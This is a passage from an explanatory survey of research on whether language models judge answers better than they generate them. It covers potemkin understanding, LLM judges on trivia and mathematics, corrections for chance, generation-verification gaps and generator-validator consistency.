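The researchers offer several possible explanations for others to test, one of which is the training objective. Next-token prediction directly rewards a model for reproducing its training text, and rewards understanding only when it helps the model do so. They argue that human learning probably encourages more than reproducing what one has seen or heard.

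"The Generative AI Paradox" also argues that a model imitates a medium more than an individual. Because its training text comes from many authors, its output tends to look right for its kind of text without being what any one well-informed author would write. This imitation captures style and overall document structure ahead of the details that comprehension questions ask about. A prompt can push the model closer to imitating a particular person, though the general tendency remains.

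The amount of training text may also matter. An average reader would need more than 32 years to read all of Wikipedia, and a model trained on far more than that can often reuse a solution it has seen where a person would have to work one out. "The Generative AI Paradox" also suggests an economic explanation. People find writing harder than reading, so automating writing is more valuable, and developers may have settled on designs that favor it.

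The argument about a medium fits the paper's data best. Workers praised GPT-4's answers for style and fullness, and GPT-4 did badly when the wrong summary differed from the right one in a name or two. The argument from the objective is harder to assess, because the same objective produced a model that checks word positions better than it places them and, in the summary study, models that follow human priorities better when judging than when writing. None of the explanations covers post-training, although OpenAI had trained both language models on human preferences.

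### Models that can explain a concept but not apply it

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models now. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models on the related question of whether a model that can define a concept can also use it.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), with f* as the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A set of questions is a keystone if any person who answers all of them correctly must hold f*. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone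 correctly but departs from f* elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake facades that look like real settlements.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked it about the result, it recognized that the words didn't rhyme.

The main test covers 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and its keystone question asks for a definition. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write an example under added constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The published failure rates are 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for writing and editing. However, the researchers doubled the classification rate so that 1 would mean guessing, so only about 28% of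 the classifications were actually wrong. The table below gives the seven models' average error rate in each field, with the doubling undone.

| Field | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In literature and game theory, models made more errors when writing than when classifying, but in psychology they made fewer. Random guessing would get half the classifications right, so the classification results in the first column make the models look better than they are. The tasks also differ in ways unrelated to the concepts. A game theory prompt might ask for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of outcomes of a certain kind. A model that understands the concept can still get the numbers wrong. In psychology, models had to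 decide whether the author of a Reddit post showed a bias, such as overestimating how much others notice them. The answer key is the majority view of three psychologists, and careful readers could disagree with it.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human baseline and that students also memorize definitions they can't apply. The objection is serious because the study's argument depends on a correct definition being good evidence of understanding in people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understand the concepts would not make the same mistakes, but they did not give people the test. The post also objects to the doubling, but its corrected table halves all three columns when only the classification column had been doubled.

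#### Whether a model accepts its own examples

Next, nine models wrote true and false examples of each concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether each was a true example. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted the kind of example it had been asked to write in 32% of cases, compared with about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answers directly, was at about 5%, so a low rate doesn't require that kind of reasoning.

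A model can also be consistent but wrong. DeepSeek-R1 almost always agreed with itself, yet 39% of its constrained examples in the main test were wrong. In a harder version, models wrote new questions, answered them, planted a subtle error in a copy of each answer, and graded both. o3-mini's grades were wrong 33% of the time. The LessWrong post calls it puzzling that reasoning models do so well on the first check but no better than other models on this one. The reason may be the planted errors, which resemble the hard options that misled GPT-4 on news summaries.

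#### Related tests up to 2026

In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had models explain a concept, write multiple-choice questions from the explanation, and later answer the questions without seeing the explanation. They report a gap between the quality of the explanations and the accuracy of the answers. But the model also writes the answer key, so a badly written question counts against it even when its later answer is right.

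Zhang (2025) reports in *Comprehension Without Competence*, a single-author preprint, that Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained how to compare decimals, even using 9.9 and 9.11 as its example, but when asked directly which was larger, it answered 9.11. Zhang attributes the error to next-token prediction, which treats describing a procedure and using it as two kinds of text to predict, with nothing to make the description guide the use. Zhang excludes models that use tools or write out long reasoning, but expects them to face similar limits.

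Some of these weaknesses persist in models from 2026. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in imaginary worlds with altered physical laws. The models typically named the altered law correctly but then calculated with a formula from ordinary physics. None of the 15 trials passed, but this understates how well the models did, because a pass required success on several checks at once and some trials passed individual checks.

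Reasoning at length before answering helps models on some reading tests. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), it raised a Claude model's accuracy on the hardest questions about deeply nested, plausible sentences from 18.0% to 58.8%. But *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found 78 subtly falsified definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one other model rejected. Sometimes a model mentioned the flaw while reasoning but still accepted the definition. All the models missed another 69 falsified definitions. These tests use texts from other sources and include no writing task, so they bear only on the understanding half of the paradox.

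### How this result and the summaries result can both be true

Oh and colleagues compare a model's judging with its own writing, while West and colleagues compare its understanding with people's. A model can judge better than it writes and still judge worse than people do.

The two studies also measure different qualities of writing. In the summary study, a model scores lower as a writer if it gives length or detail more weight than people do. In the paradox study, a written answer only has to be acceptable, so being too long doesn't lower its score and may even make the rater favor it. The judging tasks differ just as much. GPT-4o agreed closely with people on ordinary pairs of summaries, while GPT-4's 19% comes from a task in which the wrong summaries were fluent and on topic, and only a close comparison with the source would reveal the error.

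The Reddit post about the gas bill can illustrate both. GPT-4o's longer summary is accurate, so raters in the paradox study would presumably accept it, although people preferred the shorter one. A model acting as a judge might also prefer the shorter one. Suppose someone changes that summary so that the debt is for the poster's current home instead of the old college house. A judge that has learned to favor short, focused summaries could still choose it, matching human priorities but missing an error that a careful human reader would catch.

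## Question answering and mathematics: judging an answer compared with giving one

The quality of a summary is partly a matter of taste, but a trivia question or a mathematics problem has a right answer. Researchers can therefore measure both how accurately a model answers such questions and how accurately it judges answers to them.

### Trivia questions

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, made this comparison in December 2023, before some of them worked on the summary study. They had four models answer 905 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of open trivia questions such as which element has the chemical symbol Cs. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and Vicuna-13b, a small open model. Three of the researchers marked the answers by hand.

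GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 then judged the other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Each judge first wrote its own marking guide, then labeled every answer "correct", "partially correct", "incorrect" or "I don't know". When a judge chose "partially correct", the researchers asked it to choose between correct and incorrect. They excluded answers for which it still chose neither, along with those it had labeled "I don't know".

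| Judge | Its accuracy when answering | Judging GPT-3.5 | Judging GPT-4 | Judging PaLM-2 | Judging Vicuna | Average when judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | – | 78% | 77% | 33% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 88% | – | 87% | 64% | 80% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 79% | 79% | – | 52% | 70% |
| Accepting every answer | – | 79% | 88% | 66% | 46% | – |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse at judging answers than at giving them, while PaLM-2 did slightly better at judging. Oh and colleagues point out that much of the shortfall comes from Vicuna's answers. Vicuna often followed an answer with new questions, and the judges labeled such responses inconsistently.

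The last row, which is not from the study, gives the score of an imaginary judge that calls every answer correct. This score equals the accuracy of the model being judged. Averaged over the same answers that each real judge saw, it would be 67% compared with GPT-3.5's 62%, 71% compared with PaLM-2's 70%, and 64% compared with GPT-4's 80%. Including the verdicts that the researchers left out would shift these figures a little, but only GPT-4 did clearly better than the imaginary judge.

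### Right verdicts on questions the judge had missed

Sometimes a judge answered a question wrongly but accepted another model's correct answer to it. GPT-4 did this in 35 of 45 possible cases, GPT-3.5 in 118 of 161 and PaLM-2 in 296 of 332. Oh and colleagues call these verdicts paradoxical because the judge seems to lack the knowledge needed to reach them. They suspect the models agree too readily with whatever they read.

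This suspicion can be checked against their counts for questions that the judge had answered correctly. The table below converts those counts to rates.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted, on questions it had answered | Correct answers accepted, on questions it had missed | Wrong answers accepted, on questions it had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 73% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 78% | 20% |
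| PaLM-2 | 91% | 89% | 84% |

PaLM-2 accepted 84% of the wrong answers even on questions it had answered correctly, so its accepting 89% of the correct answers on questions it had missed is not evidence of hidden knowledge. GPT-3.5 was only somewhat more selective. GPT-4 rejected most wrong answers but accepted 78% of the correct answers it had failed to give, so it may be able to recognize some facts it cannot recall. But the 78% is based on 45 cases, and the study doesn't report how many wrong answers GPT-4 accepted on the questions it had missed.

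Oh and colleagues report 80 to 90% accuracy on questions the judges had answered, but the counts give 77 to 79%. The higher range fits the F1 scores in the same table, which give no credit for rejecting a wrong answer. PaLM-2's counts also add up to 1,913 verdicts, though 66% of 905 questions with three answers each would give at most about 1,790. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the picture of a judge that accepts almost every answer.

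### What guessing is worth

A judge that chooses between "correct" and "incorrect" by coin toss is right half the time, while a model that guesses the answer to an open trivia question is almost never right. Comparing the two accuracies directly therefore favors judging.

One can correct for this in the same way that Cohen's kappa corrects agreement between raters:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

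Correcting for chance can reverse whether a model scores higher at answering or judging. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of open questions correctly, then judges 100 answers to such questions, half of them right and half wrong, and gets 75 verdicts right. Its raw score is 15 points higher for judging. Chance is about 0 for answering and 0.5 for judging, so the corrected scores are 0.60 for answering and (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.50 for judging.

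The correction makes sense because the model could use its own answers to judge others. It answers 60 of the 100 questions correctly, so it could get those 60 verdicts right by comparing each answer with its own. Guessing on the other 40 would add 20 more on average, for a total of 80. With only 75 correct verdicts, the model judged worse than its own answers would have allowed.

Chance also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, write the accuracy of a judge as a weighted average:

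U = (1 − α) × (share of right answers accepted) + α × (share of wrong answers rejected)

Here α is the proportion of wrong answers among those the judge sees. They then subtract the larger of α and 1 − α from the judge's accuracy, because a judge could score that much by always giving the more common verdict. If only one answer in ten is wrong, a judge has to be right more than 90% of the time to score above zero. When half the answers are wrong, even a perfect judge scores only 0.5 after this subtraction, so one still has to divide by the gap between chance and a perfect score, as in the formula above, before comparing the result with accuracy in answering.

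When α is one half, U is called balanced accuracy, and a judge that approves every answer always scores 50%. On the trivia questions that the judges had also answered themselves, balanced accuracy is 79% for GPT-4, 59% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for PaLM-2. PaLM-2 was the only one of the three with higher raw accuracy in judging than in answering, but its balanced accuracy is so close to chance that it shows almost no ability to judge.

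However, no formula can correct for how easy the wrong answers are to rule out, and this ease made a great difference when GPT-4 picked news summaries from a list.

### When the answer is in a supplied passage

When judging answers to trivia questions, a model may fail because it doesn't know the fact or because it doesn't apply what it knows. *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) avoids the first problem by giving the model a passage that contains the information it needs. Two models answered questions from four benchmarks and then judged their own answers, with the passage available both times. SQuAD 2.0 questions are about single paragraphs, DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require combining several facts.

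Models answered questions more accurately than they evaluated their own answers on three of the four benchmarks, all except MuSiQue. If self-evaluation accuracy means the share of verdicts that are right, the models would have scored higher on those three by approving every answer. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and approves all 100 answers gives 80 right verdicts, so its self-evaluation accuracy equals its answering accuracy.

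The same arithmetic may explain the exception. MuSiQue is usually the hardest of the four, and the more often a model answers wrongly, the easier it is for its verdicts to be right more often than its answers. A model that gets 40 answers in 100 right could reject all 100 and be right 60 times. So the MuSiQue result doesn't necessarily mean models are good at checking answers that combine several facts.

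#### How much the judge reads

Bandyopadhyay also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the network processes the current one. When judging, the models gave the passage three to five times less attention than when answering, and gave the candidate answer very little. Bandyopadhyay attributes the weaker judging to this. The explanation is plausible, since a model that barely uses the passage has to rely on how believable the answer sounds.

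Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, though. The model's internal representations of later tokens, such as those of the question, can carry information from the passage, so a judge can use that information without attending to the passage itself. A judging prompt also contains more text, so attention is spread over more tokens. The evidence would be stronger if forcing the judge to attend to the passage improved its verdicts.

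A different experiment supports the idea that judges neglect the text they receive. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tests judges that mark answers against a reference answer. The researchers replaced some reference answers with a wrong name or other entity, then paired the original and altered references with answers that matched one or the other. When the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training, the judge's scores became unreliable, even though the task required only comparing two short texts.

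#### Training one role and testing the other

Bandyopadhyay then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After training on answering, the models accepted too many answers when judging, while training on judging made them worse at answering. On this evidence, training in one role doesn't improve the other and can harm it.

The experiment is too small to settle Bandyopadhyay's conclusion that the asymmetry is not an artifact of training. LoRA makes a limited adjustment to a model that is already trained, so the asymmetry could still have come from the much longer training before it. Two models are also a small sample to generalize from.

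### Using verdicts to filter a model's own answers

Other researchers start from the opposite intuition, that checking an answer is easier than finding one. If that holds, a model could write many answers, keep those it approves and learn from them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model could gain this way. Their generation-verification gap is

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

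They also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the most that was possible, and then averages over questions.

Say a model writes 100 answers to one question and 80 are right. It then approves 55 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 answers it approves, 92% are right, compared with 80% of all 100, so the gap is about 12 points. The largest possible gap is 20 points, which makes the relative gap 0.58. A judge that approved everything, or approved at random, would have a gap of zero, so the measure accounts for chance.

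A positive gap requires only that the model approve a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Despite the gap's name, the model can judge less accurately than it answers. In this example, it approved 55 right answers and rejected 15 wrong ones, so 70 of its 100 verdicts were correct, compared with 80 of its 100 answers. Its verdicts still improved the answers. A positive gap is therefore compatible with the results of Oh and Bandyopadhyay.

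Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and one verdict on each answer, using models trained on next-token prediction without post-training. On two sets of mathematics problems, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. With nearly every checking method, the smallest models had no positive gap, although they solved some of the problems. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in training. Stronger models were better at checking any given model's answers, and their own answers were harder to check.

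The results were different for trivia. The largest model in the Qwen-2 family, with 72 billion weights, correctly answered 41% of 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Keeping only the answers that the model itself approved raised this by 0.28 percentage points with one threshold for approval and lowered it slightly with another. The gain was also below one point in the smaller models. Song and colleagues had expected this. They argue that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, so asking it to check its answer adds no new information.

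On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, filtering helped only the largest of the four Qwen-2 models, raising its accuracy from 9% to 26%, even though checking a solution should be much easier than finding one. The researchers suggest that most models have seen many worked checks of mathematics in training but few of sudoku. If so, how well a model checks an answer depends on its training on similar checks as well as on how hard the check is in principle.

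Repeating the process soon stops helping. When a model was trained on the answers it had kept and then used to filter new ones, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the model could not recognize right answers that it rarely wrote.

### Facts a model can recognize but not recall

Davidson and colleagues reach a different conclusion about facts. To control what the models had learned, they invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They fine-tuned eight open models from four families on these sentences alone. Then they asked the models open questions ("What is the cure?") and yes/no questions about right and wrong candidate answers.

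In every model family, the models learned to check a fact before they could state it. For a while, their balanced accuracy at checking was well above chance while their accuracy at answering was near zero. With more training, the difference usually disappeared. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to answer collapsed, but the ability to check declined more slowly and leveled off.

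After training on sentences that gave a new answer in place of the old one, the models stated the new answer but, when checking answers, accepted both as correct. No training sentence stated that the old answer was now wrong.

The same pattern appears in larger models on real facts. When asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected false ones 88% of the time, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Correcting for chance gives (0.84 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.68, so the model was still better at checking scores than at giving them.

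Davidson and colleagues use these figures to imagine a dispute between Alice, who remembers the score correctly, and Bob, who does not. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts Alice's score and rejects Bob's in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88). It does the reverse in 2.4% of cases. In the rest, it accepts both scores or neither.

The result depends on the kind of wrong answer the model is given to judge. For questions about the weekly American song charts, GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 rejected a random top-ten song more often than a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

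One likely reason Song and colleagues found no gain on trivia from checking answers is that the model could choose only among answers it had written, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer. If the right answer is not among the candidates, even a perfect judge cannot pick it. The wrong answers are also ones to which the model gave enough probability to generate them.

*Inside-Out*, a study of hidden factual knowledge in three models, provides evidence for this. The researchers had a model answer each question 1,000 times, and for 56% of the questions it never gave the right answer. They then added the right answer to the list and used the model's internal states to score every candidate. In 9% of the questions, the right answer scored higher than every wrong one, even though the model had never written it. Filtering the model's own answers would have missed this knowledge.

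### Verdicts read from internal states

The internal scores in *Inside-Out* do not rely on the model's written verdict. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, apply the same idea to judging solutions to mathematics and science problems. They argue that judging needs much less capacity than writing, and that small models judge badly when prompted because the information is lost before it reaches the output.

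Their method has several steps:

1. Llama-3-8B writes solutions to problems from three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science).
2. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scores each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities: consistency with the problem, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy.
3. A smaller model, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, reads the same judging prompt. The researchers record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer.
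4. A simple classifier learns to predict DeepSeek's score from the hidden states, usually from fewer than 100 examples per score.

The classifier reached an average F1 score of 80 to 90% when it only had to separate high scores (4 or 5) from low ones. On the full scale from 1 to 5, it reached about 50 to 60%. On most tasks, this was over 20 points higher than the same small model scored when prompted for a verdict.

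The researchers kept equal numbers of solutions at each score, so with all five scores present, a judge that always guessed "low" would be right 60% of the time. On the full scale, the chance level is 20%, so a result of 50 to 60% is well above chance.

The small models' hidden states clearly contain information about quality that their written verdicts do not. But the classifier was trained on DeepSeek's scores, which are only a proxy for correctness. If DeepSeek overrates tidy solutions, the classifier will too. Training on those scores also taught the classifier which information to extract, so the small models did not have to identify it themselves. The study doesn't compare a small model's accuracy in solving problems with its accuracy in judging solutions, so it only indirectly supports the claim that judging needs less capacity.

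The classifiers were still useful in practice. Li and colleagues used one based on a 1.7-billion-weight model to select training data for another model. The trained model did about as well as one trained on data selected by DeepSeek, and both did better than one trained on randomly selected data.

### Judging solutions in mathematics

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared the verdicts of prompted judges with known correct answers. Each judge saw two solutions to a problem and had to decide whether both were right, neither was, or only one was, and which. Llama 3.1 70B was right on 90% of the pairs from GSM8K but only 61% of those from MATH. The judges did worst when both solutions were wrong. When both were right, the best judges recognized this more than 95% of the time, so much of a high score on an easy benchmark comes from the judges' tendency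 to call solutions correct.

When exactly one solution was right, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which model had written it. Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the generally stronger model was right, but was often below 20% when the weaker model was. The researchers could also predict 70 to 75% of the verdicts from features of the writing, such as sequences of parts of speech, and they infer that the judges rely largely on style. Some of the verdicts may be predictable this way even if the judges assess correctness, since stronger models write in their own style and are also right more often.

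Stephan and colleagues then asked how best to use a third model when two models have each answered a problem. Having the third model judge the two answers did not reliably raise accuracy. For the models they tested, having it solve the problem too and taking the majority answer of the three worked better.

#### Reasoning models as checkers

The models in that study had no training in long reasoning, which one might expect to help most with checking. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and let them continue. All the models corrected some of the mistakes, even those not specially trained to do so, sometimes with a phrase such as "Wait a minute". But every model except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, began its usual self-checking only if the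 text it had to continue was in a suitable style.

Checking one's own finished solution is harder. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) tested whether models are more accurate at choosing among their own answers than at giving answers. In 54 of 56 experiments, the results fit the hypothesis that models are not reliably better at choosing. The strongest models, including GPT-4 Turbo, were slightly better at choosing on nearly all tasks.

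*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) extends the comparison to models with post-training for reasoning. Having models check their own solutions improved results little on any task. Having them check solutions from a different model family often helped more, but the benefit shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. Models tended to favor solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and post-training for reasoning could strengthen this bias. As models improved, they became better at checking other families' work and worse at checking their own. A strong model's remaining mistakes are presumably ones it also judges to be correct, so it catches few of them when it checks its own work.

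Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models and found no meaningful change in how accurately they recalled facts or checked them. With more reasoning, the GPT 5.4 models became more likely to accept a statement, whether it was true or false, while the Gemini 3 models became less biased toward acceptance. More reasoning lets a model rework a calculation, but it cannot supply facts the model never learned, such as the score of a basketball game.

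## Agreement between the two roles, within one model and across many

When a model checks its own work, it often approves the mistakes it made while writing. Generator-validator consistency measures whether a model endorses what it wrote when asked to check it. The similarly named generation-evaluation consistency measures whether, across a set of models, those that write better also judge better. A model can have high generator-validator consistency and still be poor in both roles, because it may endorse everything it writes. Generation-evaluation consistency compares only the models' rankings in each role, so it can be perfect even if every model judges much better than it writes.

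### An early comparison at OpenAI

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compares three abilities: writing an answer, saying whether an answer has a flaw, and describing the flaw. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a text. In one example, a story mentions "Minecraft Steve", but the summary sets it in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game. The researchers trained each model on all the tasks together, so if a model failed to describe a flaw, the reason could not be that a separate critic knew less than the writer.

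Larger models' summaries had flaws that were harder to find, yet these models were generally better at criticizing their own work. Unlike small models, they could also use their critiques to improve their summaries. But Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of critiques catching up with yes-or-no verdicts as models grew. They infer that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words. GPT-4o's explanations in the summary study fit this. Its verdicts followed formality closely, but the explanations a researcher read never mentioned it.

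### Whether a model endorses its own answers

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether "7+8=15" was true or false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models contradict themselves in this way.

One of their six tasks is arithmetic. The model first gets a generator prompt for "a correct and an incorrect answer" to a question such as 89541 − 9374. In the published example, it writes 80167 and 98815. It then gets a validator prompt containing the question and one of these answers, and answers true or false to whether the computation is correct.

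The request for an incorrect answer fixes a flaw in the simplest definition of consistency, which is how often a model says "yes" when asked whether its own answer is right. A model that says "yes" to everything would score 100%. Li and colleagues therefore choose at random whether the model checks an answer that was meant to be right or one that was meant to be wrong:

consistency = share of cases in which v = r

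Here r is 1 if the prompt asked for a correct answer and −1 if it asked for an incorrect one, and v is 1 if the verdict is "True" and −1 if it is "False". A model that always says "True" now scores 50%, the same as one that guesses. For some tasks the researchers randomize the order of two options instead. For example, after rewriting a sentence to be more humorous, the model sees the original and the rewrite in random order and must say which is more humorous.

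The table gives the percentage of consistent cases for five of the tasks. "Equation" means changing one number in an equation to reach a new result, and "persona" means writing in line with a persona's beliefs when the assignment conflicts with them.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.7 | 84.4 | 75.6 |
| Equation | 66.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Persona | 79.6 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
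| Trivia | 89.6 | 86.9 | 95.3 |
| Style | 92.6 | 85.7 | 94.3 |
| Average | 79.1 | 77.0 | 75.8 |

Alpaca-30B, an open model, averaged 59.9% over these five tasks and a sixth about harmful questions. Guessing gives 50%, so GPT-4's average of 75.8% is only about halfway between chance and perfect consistency.

A low consistency rate doesn't show whether the model failed as a writer or as a judge. In the published example of the persona task, the model is asked to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate for gun control. Its text begins "The right to bear arms is critical". When asked which persona more likely wrote it, the model picks an advocate for the Second Amendment. This counts as inconsistent, but the model judged the text sensibly and failed in writing it. Alpaca-30B showed the same imbalance on the persona task, where it was 82% accurate as a judge but scored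 only 42% as a writer. Its consistency was 49%.

### Training a model on the cases where it agrees with itself

Li and colleagues then tried to make Alpaca-30B more consistent. They had it write answers and check them, kept only the cases where the two roles agreed, and fine-tuned it on both the answers and the verdicts. This method doesn't need people to supply correct answers. They repeated the process twice, each time using output from the newly trained model. The averages over the six tasks, calculated from the published results, are as follows.

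| | Consistency | Accuracy when judging | Score when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 80% | 64% |
| After round 1 | 86% | 87% | 76% |
| After round 2 | 93% | 88% | 77% |
| After round 3 | 94% | 88% | 74% |

Consistency starts at 65% here rather than 60% because the model reasoned step by step on the two arithmetic tasks. After training without the filter, it was 63%. Consistency also improved on material the model had not trained on, such as new writing styles.

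The filter can improve accuracy because answers that both roles support are more likely to be right. On trivia, these answers matched the reference about 10% more often than the others did. If one role is much stronger, the answers they agree on mostly reflect that role, and training on them improves the weaker one. The method was less reliable with the smaller Alpaca-7B, whose consistency on the style task rose from 61% to 82% but whose writing score fell from 61% to 60%.

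After the first round, Alpaca-30B's consistency rose by another eight points, but its writing score ended two points lower. Results on the equation task suggest why. After the third round, the model's consistency on that task was 97%, but 47.5% of its answers were right. A judge that caught every error would accept 47.5% of the answers meant to be right and reject all the answers meant to be wrong, for a consistency of about 74%. To reach 97%, the model had to approve most of its own wrong answers, unless the two figures come from different problems or prompts. Before training, 44% of its answers were right and its consistency was 71%, almost exactly what accurate judging would produce. Its reported accuracy as a judge was still 96% after the third round, so that test probably used answers the model hadn't written.

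Models also favor their own errors without such training. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge the same wrong answers to questions about medical images. The answers came from all six models, and the judges did not know which model had written which. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. A judge that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

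Models can also be biased against their own work. In *RefusalBench* (2025), models planted flaws such as contradictions in question-answering material and then checked the results. Most models rated their own work more favorably than other models did, by up to 25.8 points. But Claude 4 Sonnet's work passed only 75.7% of the time when it checked that work itself, compared with 97.3% across models.

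### Ranking all answers alike

Li and colleagues' consistency rate covers only answers that the model wrote. A judge also has to assess answers that the model would rarely write, such as those Davidson and colleagues imagine users proposing. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) therefore ask that, across all candidate answers, a model more readily endorse the ones it is more likely to write.

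They compare two log-odds for each answer:

writing score = log [p(answer) / (1 − p(answer))]

judging score = log [p(Yes) / p(No)]

The first score uses the probability of the answer's first token after a prompt such as "A poodle is a kind of". The second score uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after a question such as whether a poodle is a mammal. The researchers then calculate the Pearson correlation between the two scores, which is 1 when they lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

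Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, strongly preferred "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, yet gave "mammal" a low probability as the next word. Conversely, it gave "fruit" the highest probability as the continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

RankAlign trains the judge to follow the writer. It takes two question-and-answer pairs, w and l, where the model is clearly more likely to write the answer in w, and applies the loss

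L = −log σ(β × [log p(Yes | w) − log p(Yes | l)])

β is a constant, set to 1 below, and σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss. The loss is low when the judge also gives w a higher probability of "Yes".

Suppose the model writes "fruit" after the olive prompt with probability 0.40 and "mammal" after the poodle prompt with probability 0.02, so the olive pair is w. As a judge, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 for olives and 0.9 for poodles, which reverses that ranking. The log probability for olives minus that for poodles is −1.10, so σ(−1.10) = 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If training swapped the judge's two probabilities, the loss would fall to 0.29.

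Training raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation rose from 76 to 94 on category questions like these, and from 19 to 57 on trivia. Rodriguez and colleagues also trained the writer to follow the judge, but this raised the correlation less.

On trivia, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's correlation between the two roles rose from 19 to 65, but the share of correct answers it accepted as a judge fell from 64% to zero. The training loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities of "Yes", so both can fall without raising the loss. The ranking might still be useful with a lower acceptance threshold, but the trivia test contained only correct answers, so it can't show whether the ranking separates right answers from wrong ones.

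#### Correct answers that people rarely give

The olive and poodle example also shows a problem with the goal. Both statements are true, so a good judge should say "Yes" to both, but the loss can make the model less likely to say "Yes" to the poodle statement just because "mammal" is an unlikely next word.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in a later paper, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, that the raw scores should not match. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but a writer should use the first far more often. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but few people asked for an example would name oganesson.

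Their correction compares how likely the model is to give an answer when asked for a right one and when asked for a wrong one:

p(Yes) / (1 − p(Yes)) ≈ p(answer | asked for a right one) / p(answer | asked for a wrong one)

Suppose the model gives "heart attack" with a probability of 0.6 when asked for a right answer and 0.006 when asked for a wrong one. For "myocardial infarction", the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.0005. Each answer is 100 times as likely when the model is asked for a right answer, so both should get "Yes" with a probability of about 99%, even though "heart attack" is twelve times as likely in ordinary writing.

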